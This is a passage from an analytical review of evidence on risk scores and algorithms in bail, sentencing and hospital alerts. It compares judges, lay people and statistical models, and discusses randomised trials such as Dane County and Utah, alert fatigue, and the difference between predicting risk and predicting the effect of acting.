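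Equal weights work only if the inputs are on a common scale. Test scores that run from 500 to 800 would far outweigh grades that run from 3 to 4. This may partly explain why Grove and Meehl found that unweighted sums of raw scores did less well than weighted formulas.

Simple weights also have an advantage when conditions change, because a formula fitted closely to old data may fit new data badly. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, gives an example from investment. An investor can calculate the ideal share of each asset from past returns, or put the same amount into each. DeMiguel and two colleagues estimated that, for 50 assets, the calculated shares would reliably do better only with about five centuries of data.

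The predictions are still weak. A dean once dismissed the difference between the formula's correlation of 0.4 and the admissions committee's 0.2, saying "Twice nothing is nothing." The dean was wrong for a department with a fixed number of places, because doubling the correlation doubles the gain over a lottery. Dawes made a similar point in reply to critics who complained that correlations ignore the consequences of errors. He argued that most social choices involve picking the best of the available options, which requires a good ranking. Their objection is stronger when the decision depends on a threshold, as in parole.

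### What experts still contribute

Someone has to choose a formula's inputs and know whether each should raise or lower the prediction, and experts are good at both. But they can be bad at combining the inputs. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. They coded features of each biopsy and rated its overall severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the coded features had modest success in predicting survival.

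Even a single well-chosen input can predict better than the average expert. Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right about 74% of the time on average. Dawes notes that the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine of the officers did better. However, half the firms in this exercise went bankrupt, so the 80% is a poor guide to how the ratio would perform among ordinary borrowers, few of whom go bankrupt.

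Experts can do better than a rule when they have information the rule lacks. Dawes and colleagues mention an intensive-care study in which a specialist predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The specialist had examined the patients and taken their histories. A later version, APACHE-III, outperformed doctors' judgements about survival. The earlier result therefore showed that the examination was informative, but not that a doctor was the best person to combine its findings with the other facts.

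In the few early experiments that gave experts a rule's answer and let them adjust it, the results were worse than the rule alone. In one, researchers asked people to pick baseball's most valuable player from pairs of candidates and told them, correctly, that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by following the rule every time.

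### COMPAS, two facts and a crowd

American courts have used COMPAS, a commercial tool, to assess more than a million offenders since 1998. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether COMPAS does better than people with no training. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave seven facts, including age, sex, current charge and previous offences. The participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

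COMPAS predicted recidivism correctly in 65.2% of cases, while individual participants were right 62% of the time on average. When Dressel and Farid pooled the participants' answers for each defendant, the crowd was right in 67% of cases, which is statistically indistinguishable from COMPAS. A model with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was about as accurate as COMPAS, which has 137 pieces of information about each person. In Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), Dressel concluded that courts should question "the entire use of recidivism prediction instruments".

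For a court that already uses COMPAS, the comparison with the two-factor model is the more troubling one. If two facts from the file predict as well as 137, the court is paying for data collection and a secret formula without gaining accuracy. The result is weaker evidence on whether courts should use prediction at all, since the two-factor model is itself a statistical tool.

In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom had spent their careers on risk assessment, strongly objected that the experiment comparing COMPAS with lay people had made the task unusually easy. The descriptions contained almost only known risk factors, while a judge has to read through a lot of irrelevant material. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely find out. Holsinger and colleagues added that COMPAS had beaten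 the individual participants by a small but statistically significant margin.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested these objections in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people, who gave a probability for each defendant instead of a yes or no. Only some participants got feedback after each answer. The researchers also varied the outcome between rearrest for any crime, which is common in the Broward County data, and rearrest for a violent crime, which is rare. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, counting a probability above 50% as a yes.

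| | Any crime | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 48% | 11% |
| Predicting that nobody will be rearrested | 52% | 89% |
| Lay people without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Lay people with feedback (last 10 of 50 answers) | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Regression on the facts shown to participants | 68% | 89% |

Lin and colleagues reproduced the original result for predictions of rearrest for any crime, where feedback made little difference. For violent crime, people without feedback were far less accurate than COMPAS because they greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. Feedback corrected much of this error, as participants gradually learned to predict rearrest less often. Recalibration corrects a score that overestimates risk in the same way.

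COMPAS was no more accurate than predicting that nobody would be rearrested for a violent crime, but accuracy is a poor test when the outcome is so rare. The regression did slightly better than COMPAS at predicting rearrest for any crime, but it had the benefit of local data, because Lin and colleagues fitted it to 6,214 other defendants from the same county.

They then used records from another tool, the LSI-R, to test the effect of giving people more information. Some participants saw only a few basic facts, and others read a description based on ten risk factors, including employment and drug use. With the basic facts, people ranked offenders about as well as the statistical models did. The fuller descriptions improved the regression's ranking but hardly changed the participants'.

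One of these data sets covers 1,954 people on probation, 9% of whom went back to prison. If a probation service could closely supervise half of them, a lottery would reach 50% of those who later returned to prison. Lay people with the fuller descriptions would reach 58%, the LSI-R 74% and the regression 80%. In a second data set, with 311 people and a base rate of 29%, the last three figures were 57%, 62% and 66%. The extra inputs were worth having here if a formula combined them, so the two-factor result for COMPAS does not extend to every tool with many inputs.

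These experiments tested lay people, not judges, and even the fuller descriptions contained only relevant facts. Lin and colleagues think real case files would make human predictions worse. But a judge may learn something useful in the courtroom that no written description includes, and these experiments can't measure that.

### Short checklists

A court that wants a simple rule can still give its inputs unequal weights. *Psychological AI* describes a method called select-regress-and-round, which uses machine learning to pick out useful inputs and then gives them rounded weights. The resulting checklist is less precise but is meant to predict better. The nine-factor Public Safety Assessment seems to come from a similar process. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that its designers appear to have estimated the weights by regression and rounded them to whole numbers.

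According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods is mixed. They suggest that complex models do best with rich data, such as images or text, whereas courts usually record only a few facts, such as age and criminal history. With so few inputs, there may not be many complicated patterns to find.

Judges may already use short rules without writing them down. In a British experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants, and Dhami later found the same pattern in records from two courts. If judges do decide this way, a published checklist would replace an unwritten short rule with a tested one, rather than replacing a careful weighing of all the evidence.

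### Simulating bail decisions

In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues published a study comparing an algorithm with judges who made bail decisions in New York City. They trained the algorithm to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, and asked what would have happened if it had decided whom to release. This is hard to answer because nobody knows whether the defendants the judges jailed would have appeared if released.

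Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 randomly assigned cases, so the two groups of defendants should be similar. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 135 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 fail to appear.

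If the algorithm jails 100 of the 900 defendants the lenient judge released, and 35 of those 100 were among the people who failed to appear, 800 defendants remain free and 100 of them fail to appear. The total jailed then equals the strict judge's, with 100 failures to appear instead of 112. This comparison uses only observed outcomes. It cannot cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so the researchers simulated results for them under a range of assumptions.

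"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimates that using an algorithm for bail decisions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

The gains were possible because the judges ranked defendants poorly. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk defendants facing minor charges and to treat low-risk defendants facing serious charges as dangerous. As in the studies Dawes described, a model that imitated the judges' decisions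 did better than the judges.

The algorithm in this simulation was trained on local data and combined many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of earlier ones. We therefore can't use the estimates to judge what a court would gain from a nine-factor checklist. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review a study by Ben-Michael and co-authors in which the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations led to more errors than judges deciding alone, particularly needless cash bail.

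### Which judges, and which decisions

A judge who disagrees with an algorithm may care about something else or know something that the records leave out, so the disagreement may not be a mistake. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) argues that Kleinberg and colleagues, who pooled the decisions of all judges, had to assume that judges share the same goals and have equally good private information. Rambachan reanalysed the New York data one judge at a time, under weaker assumptions.

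The test checks for rankings that no reasonable goal could explain. Suppose that 60% of the defendants a judge releases from one group fail to appear. The judge also detains some people from another group, and the records of more lenient judges indicate that at most 40% of those detained would have failed to appear. If the two groups differ only in facts that should matter as evidence of risk, such as past failures to appear, the judge has ranked them the wrong way round. Strictness, leniency and private information cannot explain this ranking.

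At least 20% of the judges failed this test, and the others may also make mistakes that cannot be proved from the data. The errors were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, because these judges did not distinguish sharply enough between the two groups.

Rambachan then simulated two ways of using an algorithm. When it replaced these judges only for defendants at the extremes of risk, where the errors occurred, the results were never worse than the judges' own and were up to 20% better. When it replaced the judges for all defendants, the results depended on how one weighed failures to appear against detention, and could be up to 25% worse. Both figures are for the worst case that the data allow. These findings considerably qualify the original simulation. They give a court a good argument for relying on the algorithm for defendants it places at the extremes,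 but a much weaker one for letting it decide the cases in between.

Judges who use an algorithm can usually override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied such overrides in bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from its recommendation. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

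Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. The study covered only 62 judges, with about six in the successful group, but it suggests that banning overrides would lose some useful knowledge, while unlimited discretion mostly adds noise. A court could record each judge's overrides and their results, although it would need methods like these to account for the outcomes that nobody observes.

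### Predicting how children's lives turn out

In all these comparisons, a better method or more data might have produced a much stronger predictor. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to find out, called the Fragile Families Challenge. The organisers gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers then scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

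The best models explained about 20% of the variance in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a regression with four inputs: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams could use any method and had every incentive to do better, so their failure suggests that much of the variation cannot be predicted from a survey of this kind, whatever the model. An agency with similar data could sensibly start with the four-input regression, and should use a more elaborate model only if the small improvement justifies the added complexity.

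Predictions about individuals can also be accurate but add little beyond what can be predicted from their surroundings. Wisconsin's early warning system gives schools a score for each pupil's risk of not graduating. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues used nearly ten years of data to show that the system ranks pupils well. They also argued that the state could target help just as efficiently using only information about pupils' schools and districts. The risk of dropping out differs so much between schools that a planner can learn much of what they need from where a pupil studies. In Shirali and colleagues' model, it is better to choose schools than individuals in this situation.

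## Trials and natural experiments: whether decisions improve

Validation studies and simulations show what would happen if people followed a score. To learn whether people do follow it and whether anyone benefits, researchers have to compare decisions made with the score to similar decisions made without it.

Finding similar decisions made with and without a score is difficult. A court that adopts a score often changes its bail policy in the same year, and either change could explain why fewer people are in jail afterwards. If chance alone determines which cases come with a score, a large difference between the two groups must come from the score. Without randomisation, the most convincing studies compare cases on either side of a sharp, arbitrary cutoff, such as the day a county started using its score.

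### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the score that adds up points for nine factors, in the Dane County, Wisconsin, court from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout only in even-numbered cases. The printout gave the defendant's scores and a recommendation to require either cash bail or a "signature bond", a signed promise to come back to court. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

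Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year. The judge's decision differed from the score's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the printout and 24.5% with it, so the judge paid some attention to the score. The share of defendants who got cash bail hardly changed (25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it), because the score made the judge stricter with some people and more lenient with others.

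The changed decisions were better if they reduced the total number of errors. A signature bond is an error if the defendant then misses court or commits a crime, and cash bail is an error if the defendant would have done neither without it. Nobody can count the second kind of error, but randomisation makes it possible to work out how much the total changed.

Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the judge gives signature bonds to 750 of them. Of those 750, 180 reoffend in the group judged without the score and 170 in the group judged with it. Because the groups are alike, each contains about the same number of people who would reoffend on a signature bond. With the score, the judge therefore gives bonds to 10 fewer of these people and to 10 more of those who would not reoffend (580 instead of 570). That makes 20 fewer errors in total, although the number of errors in either group is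 still unknown.

In the real data, the score made no statistically significant difference to the judge's errors, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. The researchers also found no sign that the judge had become better at spotting when the score was wrong.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then compared the judge's decisions with those of a hypothetical court that always follows the recommendation. They could only calculate a range for the difference between the two, because nobody knows how some of the defendants who got cash bail would have behaved without it. But the range was narrow enough to show that the hypothetical court would have imposed cash bail on substantially more people who didn't need it.

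For violent crime, the unaided judge did better than the score alone if needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as missing a violent offender, which corresponds to a threshold probability above about 26%. For missed court dates, the judge did better at thresholds above about 62%. Below these thresholds, the data don't show which did better, and the score alone was not clearly better at any relative weighting of the two errors that the researchers tried. Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts about each defendant.

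The best use the researchers found for the score was to show it to the judge only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two risks. Even that would have cut the judge's error rate by only about one percentage point.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results for the whole trial. The score changed decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the court saw the score and 58% when it did not. But 28% of defendants in the group with the score committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without it. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

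Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. First, people in Dane County with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Second, cash bail had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, or on one level of bail but not another.

The second explanation could account for almost all of the result. If the score changes the decision for 13% of high-scoring defendants, and the changed decision affects the outcome for 5% of those, the score will change the outcome for fewer than 1 in 100 high-scoring defendants. A stronger predictor would not have helped much, because the court had no effective action to take.

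Griffin and colleagues' conclusion that the score "simply had no effect" is slightly too strong. With 1,891 cases, the 95% interval for a difference in reoffending extends about 4 percentage points either way. The full trial was larger, but it could still have missed a real change of one point in either direction.

The same court handled cases with and without the score. If a judge learned from the printouts that a certain kind of defendant rarely misses court, the judge would apply that lesson to cases without a printout too, and the trial would understate the score's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to study how judges' behaviour can bias such estimates. Randomising judges or whole courts would avoid this carry-over, but the trial would need many more judges or courts.

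### The same score in Utah

A later trial tested the Public Safety Assessment in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from that trial, five times as many as in the early Dane County data. Utah judges made their first decision about release without a hearing. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal records they chose to look up. For half of the defendants, the file also contained the score.

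The table compares the two trials using the published counts and percentages. "Release" means only that the judge required no cash bail, so some people counted as released stayed in jail for other reasons.

| | Dane, no score | Dane, score | Utah, no score | Utah, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score recommends release | 63.5% | 64.7% | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| Judge orders release | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
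| Judge departs from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% | 57.7% | 51.7% |

Judges who saw the score disagreed with it about six percentage points less often in both Dane County and Utah. In Dane County, changes towards and away from release cancelled out, but in Utah nearly all of them were towards release, because the judges there were much harsher than the score recommended. Utah's release rate rose by 5.3 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even so, judges who saw a recommendation to release someone refused in more than 70% of cases.

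The extra releases did not lead to a clear increase in crime. Combining the rates in the paper's tables shows that about 16.3% of defendants in the group without the score were arrested again within two years, compared with 17.1% in the group with it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.7 to 2.3 percentage points. Someone who considers cash bail a serious harm could reasonably call this a success, but a reader willing to accept much more cash bail to prevent one crime would want a narrower interval first.

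The trial does not show that the score helped judges choose the right people to release. A memo telling Utah judges to require cash bail less often might have had the same effect. To test whether the score improves those choices, a court would have to compare it with a policy under which judges release the same number of people without the score.

### Overnight switches and cut-offs

On 14 January 2013, Travis County in Texas went from using no research-based risk score to scoring more than three-quarters of the people booked into its jail. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant*, explain that the switch is useful to researchers because people booked just before and just after it should be alike except for the score. The county had not announced the date, so nobody could have timed a crime or an arrest around it. The number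 and characteristics of the people booked changed smoothly across the date, apart from a couple of small differences that chance could explain.

This method, called regression discontinuity, can support a causal claim almost as well as a trial, but only for cases near the dividing line. In the published version, Sloan and colleagues (2025) find that releases without a financial bond rose by 6.5% and detention before trial fell by 8.5%. Neither effect lasted more than two months. Violent crime before trial did not increase, but there were some signs that non-violent crime did.

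The way the score reached judges may explain why it led to more releases. Pretrial staff added up the points and made a recommendation, but passed it on only if they favoured release, so the score had little chance to make a judge stricter. It is less clear why the effect faded. Judges may have lost interest, or something else may have changed in later months, when the comparison with people booked before 14 January is less reliable.

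Virginia's score provides a second kind of dividing line. Since the early 2000s, the state's guidelines have recommended an alternative to jail or prison for certain non-violent offenders who score below a cut-off. Offenders one point below it are much like those one point above, but the judge sees a different recommendation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly affected sentencing, but judges followed it for fewer than half of the people it covered.

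The cut-off cannot show whether Virginia was better off with the score than without it, so Stevenson and Doleac compared the change in sentences after the score was introduced with the change for offenders to whom it didn't apply. This removes trends common to both groups, but it assumes that the two would otherwise have moved in parallel. Judges shifted jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones, while the overall incarceration rate for non-violent offenders did not change. That shift should have reduced crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

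Unlike bail in Dane County, prison in Virginia changed behaviour, reducing reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. But the score was a very weak predictor. Even a model the researchers built themselves explained less than 3% of the variance in reoffending, less than the flag in the running example explains.

Judges also had aims that the score didn't reflect. Young people reoffend more often, so they tend to get high scores, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The score raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 points. A judge who gives a 19-year-old with a high score a short sentence may have predicted the risk accurately but decided that it wasn't the main consideration.

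Some departures were harder to defend. Judges treated white defendants with high scores more leniently than black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities increased in the courts where the score had the most influence.

### Studies that support weaker conclusions

Most studies of court scores have neither randomisation nor a sharp cutoff. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a meta-analysis by Viljoen and co-authors, which pooled 22 observational studies, found odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. If 40% of defendants would go to jail without the tool, the first ratio implies that about 30% would with it. If 30% would reoffend without the tool, the second implies that about 27% would with it.

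These gains would be worthwhile, and they are larger than anything in the Dane County trial. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low. Places often adopt a risk score because they already want to lock up fewer people, so incarceration might have fallen there anyway.

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, began using the Public Safety Assessment in 2014 as part of a wider set of reforms. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the county released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. These results are encouraging for the reforms as a whole, but they provide little evidence of what the new score contributed, because it replaced an older risk score and the county changed other policies too.

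Matching can make the comparison fairer. Lowder et al. (2021), in *Effects of pretrial risk assessments on release decisions and misconduct outcomes*, matched 2,631 defendants who had a risk assessment with similar defendants who did not, some from the same year and some from the year before. Assessed defendants were more likely to be released without a financial condition, and police rearrested them slightly more often. Matching can only account for recorded facts, so the groups may still have differed in other ways.

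Risk scores made little difference in other places. Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) found that detention did not get noticeably shorter after a large county in the southeastern United States adopted a score, largely because judges often chose something harsher than the recommendation. The American Constitution Society (2018) published findings that reforms built around risk scores had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky and Virginia.

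The effects found in these studies differ in size and sometimes in direction. Results from the better-designed studies are more consistent. In those studies, a score moves some decisions modestly towards its recommendations, and any effect on later crime is too small to detect.

### How people override a score

Judges tend to say they use these scores. In a survey of people who work in courts that use the Public Safety Assessment, cited by U.S. Courts, 80% of judges said the tool always or often informed their release decisions. One in three thought loss of discretion was a weakness of the tool.

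The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) compares New York City judges' decisions with the recommendations of a tool that estimates how likely people are to return to court. The study covers 251,917 hearings from 2021 to 2023, according to its summary, *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*. The tool recommended release without conditions in 88% of cases.

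| Charge | Tool recommends release | Judge orders release |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% |
| Non-violent felony | 77% | 42% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% |

The gap between what New York's tool predicts and what judges consider is widest for the most serious charges. A judge may expect somebody accused of a violent felony to return to court and still worry about releasing them. The tool predicts only attendance, so it would not address that worry even if it were entirely accurate.

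Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American courts and found that they used scores strategically, to help them deal with competing pressures. Stevenson and Doleac heard something similar in Virginia. A judge who releases somebody is blamed if that person reoffends, but few people notice when a judge imprisons somebody who would have been harmless. A low score gives the judge some protection from blame for a release. This may be why sentences for sex offenders fell after Virginia introduced a score that could only recommend longer ones.

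In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) measured how often individual judges accepted a risk assessment's recommendation to release. About 15% of judges accepted it less than 40% of the time, and 22% accepted it more than 70% of the time. The judges who usually followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did. Reoffending was no higher among the defendants who came before these judges, and racial disparities in detention were smaller.

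Anwar and colleagues conclude that the reluctant judges could release more people without endangering the public. This holds only if the two groups of judges had similar defendants and the study was large enough to detect an increase in crime. Even then, the result may reflect leniency more than prediction, because the study considers recommendations to release, and a naturally lenient judge would seem to follow these closely even without looking at the tool.

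In the bail study by Angelova and co-authors, nine judges in ten did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, whereas the Dane County judge did better than the score alone. Both results can be right because the tools differed. The first was a machine-learning model, and the second was a nine-factor sum that ranked local defendants poorly and was harsher than the judge. How much freedom a court should give its judges to override a tool depends on whether its judges or the tool predict better, and on whether the tool's recommendations reflect how the court weighs the two errors.

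A high override rate is not a fault in itself. If a doctor's threshold for acting is above the flagged group's risk, she should override every flag, and it would make sense to stop sending them to her.

People also seem reluctant to change their minds when doing so would help them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one laboratory experiment in which participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's. In another, people who saw the algorithm's advice became more accurate but still did worse than the algorithm alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see little evidence of the opposite problem, in which judges treat a score as a substitute for thinking. In Virginia, judges seemed to use the score less over time.

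### Hospital alerts

Hospital alerts have an advantage over court scores, because the action that follows is often quick and fairly safe. Hospitals in north-west London introduced a digital alert that uses electronic records to identify patients who may have sepsis. *Digital Sepsis Alert*, a summary by ARC Northwest London, the research partnership that evaluated the alert, reports that hospital deaths among flagged patients fell by 14% in relative terms. Those patients were also 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour, and the alert was associated with shorter stays.

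If 10% of flagged patients would otherwise have died, a 14% relative reduction means that about 8.6% did. An alert that achieved this would be well worth having, even if most of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. But the evaluation was not a randomised trial, and mortality among flagged patients can also fall because the software starts flagging patients who are less ill. Suppose that before a hospital introduces an alert, 100 of 1,000 flagged patients die. Afterwards, nurses record vital signs more carefully, and the software flags another 160 patients who are only mildly ill and all survive. Mortality among flagged patients falls by 14%, to 100 of 1,160, or 8.6%, without the alert saving anybody.

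That case is hypothetical, and the London researchers may well have ruled it out. A hospital can avoid the problem by comparing deaths among all its patients, or by running the software silently in some wards while staff in others see the alerts. If it also chooses the wards at random and turns on the alerts in one group of wards at a time, it can separate their effect from the effect of a better winter or a new antibiotics policy.

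Giving antibiotics sooner is weaker evidence of better decisions than a fall in deaths. It shows that doctors responded to the alert, but some of the people who received the drugs sooner will not have had an infection.

In some hospitals, an automated system rather than ward staff decides when to call the rapid-response team, which comes to the bedside when a patient is deteriorating. A 2026 evaluation of one such system by Nahass and colleagues, summarised in Xi (2026), *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, found that the automatic calls were associated with fewer deaths in hospital and more visits by the team.

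This is encouraging because the Epic Deterioration Index, the kind of score behind such systems, did worse than a simple nurses' score in the Yale New Haven comparison. At the cut-off used there, only 6.3% of its alerts were correct, so a hospital that sent a team to every alert would make about 16 visits for each patient who deteriorated. If each visit takes a few minutes and the visits prevent even an occasional death, they may be worthwhile.

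But the association does not establish that using the score to choose patients caused the benefit. More patients got a visit from an experienced team, and some of them might have benefited even if the hospital had chosen them another way. A hospital could test this by sending the same number of teams to patients with the highest scores on the nurses' checklist and comparing the results.

In the nausea studies by Kappen and co-authors, patients did better only once the screen recommended an action, which is consistent with the results for automatic calls. However, only the first of the nausea studies was randomised.

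### Alert load

Even quick responses take up a lot of staff time when there are many of them. With Epic's second sepsis model, staff had to answer 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case, which would take about two to three hours at five minutes per alert. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong may also start to ignore the alerts, including the correct ones, a problem known as alert fatigue.

Alert fatigue can reverse the ranking of two predictors. Suppose staff can respond properly to at most 100 alerts per 1,000 patients and, when there are more, choose which ones at random. The table compares the flag in the running example with the more cautious flag described earlier.

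| Per 1,000 patients | Original flag | Cautious flag |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 330 | 75 |
| True cases found if staff answer every alert | 60 | 30 |
| True cases found if staff can answer 100 | 18 | 30 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold, every alert answered | 30 | 25 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold, 100 answered | 9 | 25 |

The original flag is slightly better for a hospital with a 10% threshold and unlimited time, but when time is limited, the cautious flag finds two-thirds more cases, despite having half the sensitivity and a lower AUC. A hospital that lowers the cut-off to catch more cases may therefore catch fewer.

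This calculation favors the original flag because it assumes that ignored alerts have no downside. In practice, staff have to read an alert before dismissing it, and those who learn to dismiss one kind may become quicker to dismiss others.

Muting repeated alerts reduces the load but can silence the wrong ones, as Tuttle and co-authors found. Raising the cut-off, or sending the alerts to one person whose job is to check them, would often be better. If the software provides a continuous score, staff who are short of time can also respond to the highest-scoring alerts first. They are then allocating a limited number of places rather than applying a fixed cut-off.

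### What separates successes from null results

The most important difference seems to be the action that follows the prediction. In Dane County, cash bail changed the behaviour of about one defendant in twenty, so any score could improve outcomes only a little. A visit from a rapid-response team is more likely to help a patient who is getting worse, and it does little harm to one who isn't. Both facts lower the threshold probability for a visit, so a weak predictor can be good enough to guide the decision.

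A trial can test the action and the predictor together if it randomises the action at different levels of risk. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes one such trial in Johnson County, where a model ranks about 27,000 people jailed there within the past three years by their risk of returning. Each month, a mental health team offers help to 100 of them without knowing their ranks. Some come from the fifth with the highest risk and others from the middle fifth, and each group has its own randomly chosen comparison group. If outreach keeps as many people out of jail in the middle fifth as in the top fifth, the ranking isn't helping the team choose whom to contact. If outreach works in neither group, a better model would not be worth paying for.

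The decision that the score replaces also matters. The score moved judges about as far in Utah as in Dane County, but release increased in Utah because the judges there had started out so much harsher than the score. The thin files they worked from may be part of the reason too, since a score should add more to a few paragraphs than to a hearing with lawyers. An organisation can measure the gap between a score and its current decisions before it spends anything, by running the score silently for a few months and counting how often, and in which direction, it disagrees with staff. If the two rarely disagree, the score cannot change much. If they disagree often, someone should review a sample of those cases to work out whether the score or the staff were right.

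The evidence on discretion is harder to interpret. Lowder and co-authors found more releases and less detention when decisions followed structured guidelines, and staff cannot ignore a score that automatically calls a rapid-response team. So a score usually has more effect when people have less freedom to depart from it. But a larger effect is an improvement only if the recommendations are better than the decisions they replace. Requiring the Dane County judge to follow the score would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. Restricting overrides makes most sense where the action uses few resources and is easy to reverse, and where evidence already shows that overrides are usually wrong.

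Early results may also overstate a tool's benefit. The effect in Travis County disappeared within two months, and Virginia's judges gradually relied less on their score. A six-week pilot would have missed both changes, so a court or hospital that adopts a score after a successful pilot should measure its effect again a year later.

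## Predicting risk and predicting the effect of acting

A risk score estimates what will happen to someone if nobody acts. A court or hospital also needs to know what will happen if it acts, because the benefit of acting is the difference between the two outcomes. Net benefit calculations instead assume that everyone who would have the outcome gains equally from the action. When that assumption is wrong, a court or hospital can act on the wrong people even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

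Imai and colleagues, who analysed the Utah bail trial, divide defendants into four types by how each would behave under the two possible decisions.

| Type | If released | If given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Not rearrested | Not rearrested |
| Preventable | Rearrested | Not rearrested |
| Backlash | Not rearrested | Rearrested |
| Hopeless | Rearrested | Rearrested |

Preventable and hopeless defendants both count as high-risk, but cash bail changes the outcome only for the preventable ones. Safe and backlash defendants both count as low-risk, but cash bail makes the outcome worse for backlash defendants, for instance because they lose their jobs after a week in jail.

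In a hypothetical court, a score sorts 300 defendants into three equal groups.

| Per 100 defendants | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 88 | 66 | 38 |
| Preventable | 4 | 20 | 5 |
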